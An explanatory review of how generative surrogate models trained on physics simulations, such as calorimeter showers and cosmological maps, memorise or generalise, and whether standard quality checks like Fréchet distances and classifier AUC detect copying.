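# Memorisation and generalisation in generative models trained on simulated data

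## What does it mean for a generative model to memorise simulated events?

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new examples of the same kind. Physicists train such models on the output of simulators, which are programs that calculate from known physical laws what a detector would record or how matter would clump together as the universe ages. The trained model then acts as a surrogate for the simulator: it produces, in a fraction of a second, events that would otherwise take seconds or even months of processor time. (An event is one simulated example, such as a particle collision or a map of cosmic gas.)

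The surrogate learns from a finite training set of simulated events. It may memorise these events and generate them again, exactly or with small changes, or it may generalise and generate new events that follow the simulator's true distribution. The two outcomes can be hard to tell apart by eye, because a copied event originally came from the simulator and so looks realistic.

### Why physicists replace their simulators

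Simulation at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider near Geneva, starts from a Lagrangian, the formula that specifies which particles exist and how they interact. Physicists can therefore simulate collisions in any hypothetical world they can describe with a Lagrangian (Plehn, Butter and colleagues, 2024, *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists*). *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes the chain of programs that follows. An event generator computes the first hard collision between the particles. Other programs simulate how the outgoing particles radiate and bind into composite particles, and a detector simulation then tracks those particles through the detector material.

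Detector simulation usually takes the most computing time, and the calorimeter is the slowest part to simulate. A calorimeter is a block of dense material that stops a particle and measures its energy. The particle sets off a cascade of secondary particles, called a shower, and the standard package, Geant4, has to track all of it. Paganini, de Oliveira and Nachman (2018), in *CALOGAN*, timed this on a simplified calorimeter with 504 cells in three layers. Geant4 took 1,772 milliseconds per shower on an ordinary processor. Their surrogate, CaloGAN, took 0.012 milliseconds per shower on a graphics processor when it produced 1,024 showers at once. Much of that speedup of about 150,000 times comes from the change of hardware, but even on an ordinary processor the surrogate took only about 2 milliseconds per shower.

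They trained CaloGAN on 100,000 Geant4 showers for each type of particle, which would take one processor about two days to generate at the measured speed. They estimate that the LHC's high-luminosity phase would require far more, hundreds of billions of simulated events. Adelmann, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) report in *New directions for surrogate models and differentiable programming for High Energy Physics* that detector simulation already used 40% of the grid computing time of the two big LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, during the collider's second run.

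Cosmologists run far fewer simulations, but each one takes much more computing time. An N-body simulation follows particles of dark matter as gravity pulls them together out of the nearly uniform early universe. A hydrodynamical simulation adds gas, star formation and the energy that stars and black holes release into their surroundings. *The CAMELS project* (2020) introduced a suite of 4,233 simulations of both types. Each covers a cube only about 120 million light-years across, small enough for the project to run at least 1,000 variations of the physical parameters. According to *FastPM* (2026), one hydrodynamical CAMELS run takes about 3,000 processor hours and its matched N-body run about 250, so a thousand hydrodynamical runs take about three million hours. Flagship simulations cover larger volumes and need far more time per run. *Cosmo-FOLD* (2026) reports about 18 million hours for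 one of them, TNG100. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, Pan and Kern (2026) trained surrogates on 128-by-128-pixel maps of hydrogen gas, sliced from the CAMELS runs.

### How the models produce events

The main families of model all transform random numbers, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, into events. They differ in how training finds the transformation.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an event. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether an event was generated or came from the training data. Training alternates between the two networks, so that the generator's output becomes harder to distinguish from the training events. In CaloGAN, the generator takes 1,024 random numbers and a requested energy and returns three images, one for each calorimeter layer.

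A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses each training event into a short list of numbers, with a decoder, which reconstructs the event from that list. Training penalises poor reconstruction and pushes the compressed lists towards a Gaussian distribution. To generate an event, one draws a list from the Gaussian and runs only the decoder on it.

A normalising flow maps events to random numbers through an invertible transformation whose local stretching is easy to calculate, so the model gives an explicit probability density for any event. Training raises that density at the training events.

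A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise to the events, and the network learns the score, the gradient of the log density of the noised data. Roughly speaking, the score points from a noisy event towards more probable ones. To generate an event, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps. Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network learns a velocity that carries each point of noise along a deterministic path to an event. Both methods evaluate the network many times per event, which makes them slower than a GAN.

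As of 2026, Diefenbacher and colleagues regard diffusion models and especially flow matching as the state of the art for generating events. Normalising flows remain the usual choice where an analysis needs the density. GANs and VAEs are mostly no longer among the leading methods, though some surrogates use a VAE to compress the data before applying a diffusion model. A similar shift has occurred for maps of gravitational lensing, the distortion of galaxy images by intervening matter. In *Increasing the Precision of Surrogate Models for Weak Lensing Mass Maps*, Li and Kacprzak (2026) judged GAN surrogates too imprecise for survey work and built theirs with flow matching.

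Newer methods can also copy their training data. *Macrocanonical Generator Networks* (2026) compared a GAN, a flow-matching model and a diffusion model on simulated physical fields. When trained on a single field, all three models memorised it, even when the training data also included shifted versions of it.

### The truth, the training set and the model

The true distribution, p_data, gives the probability of every event the simulator could produce. Nobody can write it down for a calorimeter, and running the simulator only yields samples from it. The training set is a sample of n_train events, so it differs somewhat from p_data by chance. The model has its own distribution, p_gen, from which it can generate any number of events. The aim is for p_gen to match p_data, but the model is trained only on the training set, including its chance differences from p_data.

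n_train can also overstate how much independent information a training set holds. *Learning cosmic web environments with diffusion models* (2026) trained a model on 100,000 patches of the matter distribution, all from 64 simulations. Patches from the same simulation share its initial conditions, so together they probably hold much less information than 100,000 independent patches would.

### Copying and smoothing with ten points

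The kernel density estimate, a far simpler generative model, shows how p_gen can relate to the training set. It places a Gaussian on every training event and averages these Gaussians. To draw a sample, we pick a training event at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation h, called the bandwidth, which is the model's only setting. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, used this model as a test bed because they could make it copy training data by shrinking the bandwidth.

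Suppose a simulator returns a single number whose true distribution is the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ten runs return −1.6, −1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9. Three different bandwidths give three very different surrogates.

| Source of new events | Average distance to the nearest of the ten | Standard deviation | Density at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
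| Estimate with h = 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.98 | practically 0 |
| Estimate with h = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Estimate with h = 3 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.13 |

At h = 0.01 the estimate is ten separate spikes. The generated events lie about sixteen times closer to the training events than fresh simulator events do, although their overall spread is almost exactly right. At h = 0.5 the spikes merge into a single peak that resembles the true distribution, and the generated events are about as far from the training events as fresh simulator events are. At h = 3 the peak is so broad that about a third of the generated events fall more than 3 units from zero, compared with 0.3% of simulator events.

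Choosing the bandwidth h of a kernel density estimate by its fit to the training events would select the model that copies them most closely, because, as Meehan and colleagues note, the likelihood it gives those events grows without limit as h approaches zero. The likelihood of a held-out set, meaning events from the same simulator that were not used to train or choose the model, is instead highest at a middle value of h. This applies directly to diffusion models. Merger and Goldt (2026) explain in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a perfectly trained and infinitely flexible diffusion model would itself be a kernel density estimate, with the noise level as its bandwidth.

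### Memorisation and its relatives

Memorisation, or data-copying, means generating events that lie closer to particular training events than fresh events from the simulator would. The comparison with fresh events is essential because even a perfect model will sometimes generate an event close to a training event. Meehan and colleagues formalise it by comparing the distance from a generated event to its nearest training event with the same distance for a fresh event. For a perfect model, the generated event is farther away with probability one half. If that probability is below one half in some region of the space of events, the model is copying there.

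*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) instead defines copying around each training event. If p(B) and q(B) are the shares of simulator events and generated events in a ball B around a training event, a generated event in B counts as a copy when q(B) ≥ λ p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ. The user chooses λ > 1 to set how large an excess counts as copying, and γ to keep the ball small. The copy rate is the share of generated events that are copies of any training event. It is 1 for a model that picks training events at random and 0 for a perfect model. In the ten-point example, the interval within 0.02 of the training value 0.2 holds 1.6% of simulator events. The estimate with h = 0.01 puts 9.5% of its events there, about six times the simulator's share, while the estimate with h = 0.5 puts 1.4% there.

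Surrogates can fail in other ways. In mode collapse, a particular weakness of GANs, the model generates only part of the range of events the simulator produces. An underfitted model is too coarse to capture the distribution, like the estimate with h = 3. Ordinary overfitting is a gap between a model's performance on the training set and on held-out events, typically after too much training. Such a gap can be harmless in prediction tasks, where neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Maillard and Goldt (2026) stress in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* that it is seldom harmless in generative models, because one that reaches zero training loss typically reproduces its training examples.

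These failures can occur separately. A model that draws at random from the whole training set produces only copies but has no mode collapse. If the true distribution has two separate peaks and the model reproduces only one of them perfectly, it has mode collapse without copying. Copying and underfitting can also occur together and hide each other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model that returns a training point 40% of the time and otherwise draws from a blurred version of the data. The blurred points lie so far from the training set that an average over all distances reveals neither problem.

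Memorisation and generalisation can also coexist. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) treats overfitting as a property of the whole model and memorisation as a local effect, which arises where training events are too sparse to support a density estimate between them. In its experiments with VAEs, memorisation could appear early in training, so stopping sooner may not prevent it. The ten points show the local effect at a bandwidth of 0.15. The estimated density midway between −0.1 and 0.2 is 0.39, close to the true value of 0.40. The estimate is four times the true value at the isolated point 1.9, and less than an eighth of it in the gap at 1.5.

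Merger and Goldt found the same pattern in diffusion models that they trained on small photographs. The models were most likely to reproduce isolated training images, while in crowded regions of the data they generated new ones. In physics, the isolated events would be the rare ones, which searches for new particles often depend on.

A lack of copies does not prove that a model has generalised. Pan and Kern note that random noise would also count as novel under their novelty score. When trained on 1,024 maps, their surrogate no longer returned copies, but its maps lacked about a third of the large-scale structure in the real ones.

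### What is different about simulated events

The usual worry about memorisation in models trained on photographs or medical records is that they will leak private data or reproduce copyrighted work. Simulated showers contain no private data, and copyright is seldom a concern.

Another advantage of simulation is that researchers can generate new samples from the true distribution if they have enough computing time. A physicist can run Geant4 again, but nobody can collect a thousand more photographs from the exact distribution behind a photo collection. A thousand held-out showers of the CaloGAN type take about half an hour on one processor, while a thousand held-out CAMELS runs would take another three million hours. The slower the simulation, the more its users need a surrogate and the harder it is to check the surrogate this way. Diefenbacher and colleagues also point out that a held-out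 set larger than the surrogate's intended output would defeat the purpose of having a surrogate.

Memorisation makes results look more precise than they are. The error on an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent events. If a surrogate has memorised 1,000 showers and a physicist draws a million from it, the standard formula applied to the million gives an error about 32 times smaller than 1,000 independent showers can justify. The copies add no information to the training set, whereas samples from a surrogate that generalises may estimate the true distribution more precisely than the training set does, an effect physicists call amplification.

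Pan and Kern measured a related effect in cosmology. They used a surrogate to generate maps of universes with a given density of matter, then estimated the density back from the maps. A surrogate trained on only 64 maps produced near-copies of them, and the nominal 68% intervals estimated from its output contained the requested density in just 9 of 32 cases, compared with 27 for maps from the simulation itself.

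## Why do trained models not simply reproduce their training events?

The denoising task used to train diffusion models has an exact best solution for any finite training set, and a model that reached it would generate only training events. Researchers agree that real networks usually do not reach this solution, but they disagree about whether the main reason is the number of parameters, the architecture or the length of training.

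### The exact solution of the denoising task

To train a diffusion model, one picks a training event x_i at random, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and has the network recover x_i from the noisy event u. The loss is the average squared difference between the network's output D(u) and x_i. Learning to denoise is equivalent to learning the score, because the score at u equals (D(u) − u)/σ².

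The same u could have come from several training events. Each event has the same chance of selection, so the probability that u came from x_i depends only on how far the noise would have had to move it:

w_i(u) = exp(−|u − x_i|² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−|u − x_j|² / 2σ²)

This form is known as a softmax. The expected loss at u is Σ_i w_i(u) |D(u) − x_i|², and setting its derivative with respect to D(u) to zero gives

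D(u) = Σ_i w_i(u) x_i

The best output is therefore an average of the training events, weighted towards those closest to u. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) call it the empirical Bayes denoiser in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*.

Suppose the training set contains two events, at 0 and 1, and the network receives u = 0.4. The weight on event 1 divided by the weight on event 0 is exp((u − 0.5)/σ²). With σ = 0.1, this ratio is e^(−10), so event 0 has nearly all the weight and the denoiser returns 0.00005. With σ = 1, the ratio is e^(−0.1), or 0.90, and the denoiser returns 0.475, close to the midpoint of the two events.

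Now suppose the simulator can return any number between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and 0 and 1 are the two values it happened to produce. The correct denoiser averages over the whole interval instead.

| Noise σ | Exact solution for training events 0 and 1 | Correct denoiser for the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.40 |

At high noise, a network can learn the exact solution and still be almost right. At low noise, the exact solution moves an input of 0.4 to the nearest training event, while the correct denoiser leaves it at 0.4. Whether a model copies its training events therefore depends mostly on how closely it fits the exact solution at low noise.

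During sampling, σ falls in small steps, and each step moves u towards D(u). In the deterministic version, du/dσ = (u − D(u))/σ. Once σ is small compared with the distances between training events, D(u) is the nearest training event. The gap between u and that event then shrinks in proportion to σ, so u reaches the event when σ reaches zero. In the example, the pulls of the two events balance at 0.5, so every path that starts below 0.5 ends at 0 and every path that starts above it ends at 1.

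Flow matching has the same problem. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (Biferale and Buzzicotti, 2026) shows that the exact flow-matching solution is also an average, over the velocities of all the paths between noise and data that pass through a given point. With a finite training set, all those paths lead to training events.

### How early a path becomes tied to one event

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, worked out when copying sets in during sampling. They assumed a perfectly trained model and let the number of training events and the number of dimensions d both grow large. A path begins as featureless noise. It then settles into one broad class of data, such as horses rather than cars, and later becomes tied to one particular training event, a transition they call collapse. For data in Gaussian clusters with standard deviation s in every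 dimension, their result puts collapse at the noise level

σ_C = s / √(n_train^(2/d) − 1)

CaloGAN has d = 504 cells and n_train = 100,000 training showers, which gives σ_C = 4.6 s. The path's endpoint is therefore fixed while the noise is still almost five times larger than the variation between showers. Lowering σ_C to s would take 2^(d/2) training showers, or about 7 × 10^75. Real showers have far fewer than 504 independent dimensions because the energies in neighbouring cells are correlated, but the required number of showers still grows exponentially with the number of independent dimensions.

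Biroli and colleagues tested the theory on photographs. They trained oversized networks on only 200 or 2,000 images, because with more images the networks could not represent the exact solution at low noise. They duplicated a half-denoised image, continued sampling from the two copies with independent noise, and recorded how often both ended at the same training image. The outcome changed from different endpoints to the same one near the predicted collapse. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages in models of discrete data.

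No simulator will supply exponentially many events, so a diffusion model that generalises must owe this to an imperfect fit of its training task.

### Two training times

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how the fit develops during training. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

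Quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 × n_train steps, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and about 5 million for 16,384. Between the two times, the model generated good new faces. With fewer than roughly 330 photographs, the model starts to copy before it has learned to generate well. If the same numbers applied to cosmological maps, this would also happen to a surrogate trained on 64 of them, like the one with which Pan and Kern obtained near-copies.

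They probably do not apply exactly, because both times depend on the network and the optimiser. In the same experiments, doubling the width of the network halved both times, and with Adam, the optimiser most people use, both came after far fewer steps. The proportionality to n_train is more general. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently reports it for networks of about 500 million parameters trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. The paper also reports the same law for text, and shows that before copying begins, two models trained on separate sets of faces turn the same noise into nearly the same image.

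Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time before a model began to memorise grew in proportion to the training set size, n_train, even when they used the entire training set at every step. After a given number of steps, every model had processed each image equally often, so the less frequent repetition of each example in a larger set does not fully explain the delay.

Favero and colleagues explain the law with a simplified model of training called kernel regression. At low noise, the exact solution contains a narrow pattern around each training event that points towards that event. Each pattern affects only a fraction 1/n_train of the training data, so gradient descent learns it more slowly when n_train is larger. The broad shape of the distribution affects all the data, so the time needed to learn it does not depend on n_train. Their calculation gives a memorisation time of at least order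 n_train/σ^ν, where the exponent ν depends on the type of network. Networks with one hidden layer followed this scaling in their experiments.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping means ending training before copying begins. In practice one tracks the loss on the training set and on a held-out set. The two fall together at first, and later the training loss continues to fall while the held-out loss rises. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the losses always separated somewhat before copies appeared, so stopping at the separation leaves a margin. Favero and colleagues stopped one of their models at this point, after training it on 16,384 images. None of its images were copies, and it had a Fréchet inception distance of 5.4, the lowest of its entire training run. (This distance compares summary statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.)

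Early stopping cannot supply information that the training set lacks. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, whose rules operate at several levels, from neighbouring symbols up to the whole string. For one version of the grammar, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 strings. Models trained on at least that many produced mostly valid new strings before they began to copy training strings. For models trained on fewer, the error rate fell only when copying started, because the copied strings were valid. In a deeper grammar that needs about 10,000 strings, a model trained on 1,024 learned the local rules but never the global ones.

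A physicist who trains a surrogate on too few simulations and stops early should similarly expect it to get the small-scale texture right but the large-scale structure wrong. Training longer might then appear to correct the large-scale structure when the surrogate is actually starting to reproduce its training events. This is a real risk in turbulence research, where, as Biferale and Buzzicotti point out, nobody has even thousands of independent samples of fully resolved three-dimensional flow.

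### Dataset size, network size, batch size and learning rate

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) varied four settings on CIFAR-10 but kept the type of network fixed. They used rectified flow, a form of flow matching, and measured accuracy by a distance between the distributions of generated and real images. They took memorisation to start when the training and test losses separate.

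| Setting they increased | Range | Start of memorisation | Best accuracy before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Network parameters | 3 to 201 million | Sooner | Better |
| Images per step (batch size) | 16 to 128 | Sooner, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Later, counted as steps × learning rate | Better |

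Larger networks began to copy their training images sooner, but they were also more accurate before that point. The ratio of parameters to training images alone can't easily explain this, because enlarging the network would then be like shrinking the training set, and accuracy should fall. For a surrogate, this suggests using a large network and stopping training before it starts to copy, rather than choosing a network too small to memorise.

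Marion and Wu's batch-size result conflicts with earlier work. If doubling the batch halves the number of steps to memorisation, as they found, then memorisation depends on the number of passes through the training set. Favero and colleagues found instead that memorisation starts after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set, and concluded that it depends on the number of steps rather than on repeated visits to the data. The full-set experiment by Bonnaire and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Marion and Wu tested no batches larger than 128 and used a different optimiser from Bonnaire and colleagues, so both results may hold under the conditions tested. Until the conflict is resolved, it is not safe to apply a stopping time found at one batch size to another.

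Marion and Wu also compare their learning-rate result with an earlier theory, which holds that the exact solution lies in a very narrow minimum of the loss where gradient descent with large steps cannot settle. However, that theory describes where training ends, and the gain in accuracy appeared partway through.

### States between generalising and copying

A model can also go wrong without reproducing any training event. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) approaches this through associative memories. These networks store patterns as valleys in an energy landscape and retrieve a pattern by moving downhill from a damaged version of it. When such a network stores too many patterns, extra valleys, known as spurious states, appear that match none of the stored patterns.

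The noised training distribution of a diffusion model has an energy of the same mathematical form. In the two-event example, the energy has valleys at 0 and 1 when σ is below 0.5. At higher σ they merge into a single valley at 0.5, where there is no training event. The exact solution splits this valley again as the noise falls, but a network that has not learned the low-noise detail may keep the single valley.

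Pham and colleagues first trained models on points from a circle. With 2 points, the valleys lay at the training points. With 9, some lay elsewhere, and with 1,000, they had joined into a continuous ring. They then trained models on four image collections, with 38 training-set sizes for each, and generated four times as many images as each training set held. They classed an image as spurious if it closely matched another generated image but no training image. One model, for example, repeatedly generated a shirt with a single sleeve, although its training set contained no such shirt. As the training set grew, copies became rarer, and the share of spurious images peaked during this decline.

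A spurious state in a surrogate would create a false cluster of near-identical events. Comparing generated events with each other would reveal the cluster, but comparing them with the training set would not, because the cluster is far from all training events.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues describe a different intermediate state. They analysed a mathematical model of very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, with n_train comparable to the number of dimensions d. Training passes through three stages:

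- At training times of order d, the model learns the correlations in the data, strongest first, and generalises as well as it ever will.
- At times that are higher powers of d, it drives the training loss to nearly zero with narrow corrections around the training events. Everywhere else its output is right only for pure noise, and it has lost the correlations it had learned.
- Only after times longer than any power of d does it reach the exact solution and copy.

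In the middle stage the model overfits badly but does not copy, because sampling paths almost never come close enough to a training event for the narrow corrections to affect them. Such a model would pass any test for copying but be useless as a surrogate. The theory is severely limited because its generated distribution is Gaussian through the first stage and into the second, which means it cannot represent a surrogate that has learned realistic showers. The theory still establishes that overfitting and copying can be separate events, which agrees with the lag that Bonnaire and colleagues measured.

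Marion and Wu may have seen a related effect in a real network. In a typical run on 2,048 images, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose while the training loss was already low, and then fell again. They could not explain this pattern, and it did not recur in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection. Nobody has shown that it has the same cause as the middle stage in the theory. Until its cause is known, anyone who stops training a surrogate early should check the accuracy of the stopped model.

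Surrogates that take an input, such as a particle's energy or a set of cosmological parameters, can also generate new outputs that vary too little. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) studies models in which each training image has its own detailed condition. Given a condition from the training set, such a model returned the matching training image. Given a new condition, it produced new and suitable images, but they were nearly identical to each other. The closest case in physics would be a surrogate that adds fine detail to a coarse simulation, since the coarse simulation almost identifies the training event. Such a surrogate could appear to generalise while its outputs lacked nearly all the variation that the fine detail should have. The risk is probably smaller for a surrogate that takes only an energy value, which carries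 much less information.

Physicists can also condition an unconditional model after training by steering it towards a set of observations. Biferale and Buzzicotti warn that any copying in the unconditional model then carries over to the conditioned output.

### Capacity, architecture or training time?

A network with too few parameters cannot represent the exact solution. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains memorisation this way and shows that, for a fixed model, adding training data raises the training loss and ends the copying. Bonnaire and colleagues accept this explanation for very large training sets. They argue that once the training set exceeds a threshold that depends on the network, a model will not memorise however long it trains. But capacity cannot explain why a network of 500 million parameters, which was large enough to memorise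 its 2,048 training images, generated new images before it began to copy them.

A model's architecture can prevent copying by limiting which parts of a noisy event influence each part of the output. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) analyses denoisers in which each output pixel depends only on a patch around that pixel. The best such denoiser still averages training images, but it weights each one by how well its patch matches the noisy patch. Neighbouring parts of the output can therefore come from different training images and form a new combination. The denoiser copies if the noisy patch carries more information about its source than the logarithm of n_train (about 17 bits for 100,000 images), because the patch then identifies one training image.

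The number of images needed to avoid copying therefore grows exponentially with the information in a patch, not with the dimension of the whole image as in the analysis by Biroli and colleagues. The patch also has to shrink as the noise falls, because a less noisy patch contains more information. These patch-based denoisers predicted individual images from real networks with a squared correlation of about 0.9. The agreement was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training set and then slowly declined. So the architecture seems to determine what these networks learn first, but it does not rule out the exact solution.

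According to Marion and Wu, the question of why large models do not memorise is mostly solved: the time to memorisation grows with the training set until it exceeds any realistic training budget. The evidence supports this for large training sets, but the question remains open for cosmology and turbulence, where training sets are small and the window before copying begins may be narrow or absent. Marion and Wu also stress that a long delay before copying does not explain why the output is good in the meantime. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that has no useful architecture, which takes extremely long to copy but still generates only Gaussians. Training time seems to be the main reason that large networks do not copy, while architecture seems to explain much of why their output is realistic.

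### Other kinds of model

The two-times picture comes from diffusion models and flow matching, and other models memorise in different ways. A flexible enough normalising flow can keep lowering its training loss by placing ever narrower spikes of density at the training events, as the kernel density estimate does when its bandwidth shrinks. This is easy to detect because one can evaluate the flow's density directly on held-out events.

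If an autoencoder's encoder gives an isolated event its own region of code space (the space of compressed lists), the decoder can return that event for every code in the region. A GAN's generator never receives training events and learns only through the discriminator. If the discriminator has memorised the training set, it will reject everything else, which pushes the generator towards copies. The generator may also end up producing only a few events that the discriminator accepts, so copying and mode collapse can occur together.

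### Training on fresh events

A fast enough simulator removes the need for a finite training set. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) notes that ordinary training draws new noise at every step but reuses the same clean events. If the simulator also supplies new events at every step, the loss becomes an average over the true distribution. Its exact solution is then the correct denoiser, shown in the right-hand column of the earlier table, so fitting the loss more closely improves the surrogate instead of making it copy training events.

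The computing time needed to train without repeating events depends on the simulator. The networks of Bonnaire and colleagues needed about 100,000 training steps of up to 512 images each to generate well, or about 51 million images if none were repeated. If a shower model needed as many, Geant4 would take about 25,000 processor hours to produce them at the speed measured for CaloGAN's calorimeter, or roughly a day on a thousand processors. That is little computing time compared with simulating the hundreds of billions of events the LHC experiments will need. Producing as many hydrodynamical simulations, at 3,000 processor hours each, would be infeasible.

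A physicist with a fixed set of events could also practically rule out memorisation by using each event only once, since copying in the experiments on faces began only after about 150,000 passes through the training set. But one pass through 100,000 showers in batches of 512 takes about 200 steps, far too few to learn the distribution. Most surrogates therefore have to reuse their events many times, and their makers have to check whether copying has begun.

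## Do the usual checks of a surrogate's quality reveal memorisation?

The usual checks mostly do not reveal memorisation. They compare a large sample of generated events with a large sample from the simulator. A surrogate that only replays its training events can pass them, because those events came from the simulator and so have the right distribution, apart from chance differences.

### Histograms and power spectra

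Most checks start from observables, which are physical quantities calculated from each event. For a calorimeter shower, these include the energy in each layer, the total energy as a fraction of the incoming particle's energy, the shower's centre and width, and the share of cells with no energy. A histogram of each observable for generated showers should match the one for Geant4 showers.

The CaloChallenge, a community competition between shower surrogates, measured the mismatch by the separation power. Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *CaloChallenge 2022*, define it as

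S = ½ Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / (a_i + b_i)

where a_i and b_i are the shares of the two samples in bin i. It is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that do not overlap.

Histograms of single observables miss errors in how the observables vary together, so the challenge also compared the correlations between layer energies. Histograms that pool all showers can also match Geant4 even when the surrogate gets the variation from one shower to the next wrong, as *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training* (2026) explains. Replayed showers have neither error, because they are real Geant4 showers.

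Cosmologists usually check the power spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations in a map at each length scale. A copied map has the same power spectrum as the original, and at least one cosmological surrogate has passed this check while copying.

### Fréchet and kernel distances

The Fréchet physics distance (FPD) combines many observables into a single number. It fits a multivariate Gaussian to the observables of each sample. If the Gaussians have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared distance between them is

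|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The formula depends only on the means and covariances, and a surrogate can get both right by copying its training data. For a single observable, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the earlier example with ten training points, this gives 0.002 for the kernel density estimate that copies (h = 0.01) and 0.012 for the one that generalises (h = 0.5), so the copying estimate gets the better score.

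The kernel physics distance (KPD) uses a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two events, and does not assume Gaussians. It is the average of k over pairs of simulated events, plus the average over pairs of generated events, minus twice the average over mixed pairs. It is zero on average if the two distributions agree. Diefenbacher and colleagues prefer the KPD for formal tests because its statistical behaviour is known, so it gives p-values, unlike the FPD. But it can be noisy. For photon showers in the CaloChallenge, the KPD could not distinguish some surrogates from Geant4, although the FPD and the classifiers could.

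The KPD is not much better at detecting replay. If a surrogate draws at random from 100,000 training events, only one in 100,000 pairs of generated events consists of the same event twice, so these repeats hardly change the average over pairs.

### Classifiers and the density ratio

The most sensitive of the standard checks trains a neural network to separate generated events from simulated ones. For each event x, the network outputs a number C(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the simulator. If it trains on equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible output is p_data/(p_data + p_gen), and therefore

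w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x)) = p_data(x) / p_gen(x)

This is the density ratio, w. Where w = 2, the simulator produces such events twice as often as the surrogate does. For a good surrogate, w is close to 1 nearly everywhere.

Many studies report only the AUC, the area under the classifier's receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen simulated event gets a higher w than a randomly chosen generated one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the samples perfectly.

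Das, Favaro and colleagues (2024) show in *How to understand limitations of generative networks* that the AUC can fail to detect missing rare events. They took simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, and removed those with the highest masses. A classifier trained to separate the cut sample from the full one had an AUC of 0.495, no better than chance. But the distribution of w had a long tail of large values, all from the full sample, which identified the missing heavy jets. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore little evidence that a model handles rare events correctly, and these are also the events that diffusion models are most likely to copy.

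The result also depends on what the classifier receives as input. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Generative Models in Calorimeter Shower Simulation* (Ahmad, Venkataswamy and Fox, 2024) compared two diffusion models on photon showers. When the classifier received the energy in every cell, CaloDiffusion's showers were harder to tell from Geant4's than CaloScore's were (AUC 0.63 against 0.77). When it received physical observables, the order reversed, with an AUC of 0.70 for CaloDiffusion and 0.60 for CaloScore.

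In principle, a perfect classifier would detect a surrogate that replays its training events, because all of p_gen sits on those events, making w zero there and infinite everywhere else. But a real classifier learns a fairly smooth function from a limited sample. Such a function usually can't resolve the difference between replayed events and the simulator's distribution, so the classifier will usually estimate w close to 1.

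Repeated events are an exception. For electron showers, the CaloChallenge classifiers trained on 60,000 generated showers and scored 20,000 others. If a surrogate had drawn all its showers at random from a training set of 100,000, about 45% of the scored showers would also have appeared among the 60,000. A classifier that had memorised the 60,000 would recognise these repeats, and its AUC could reach about 0.73. If the surrogate had instead returned each training shower exactly once, there would be no repeats to recognise.

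### What shower surrogates have to pass

The CaloChallenge received 31 submissions, many for more than one of its four datasets, which range from 368 to 40,500 cells per shower. It applied all the shower checks described so far. It also trained a single classifier to tell all the submissions apart, then recorded which submissions the classifier assigned the Geant4 test showers to.

None of the challenge's metrics compares generated showers with the training showers. Four of them (precision, density, recall and coverage) use nearest neighbours, but only among generated and held-out showers. Coverage, for example, is the share of held-out showers that have a generated shower nearby, so it can detect mode collapse but not copying.

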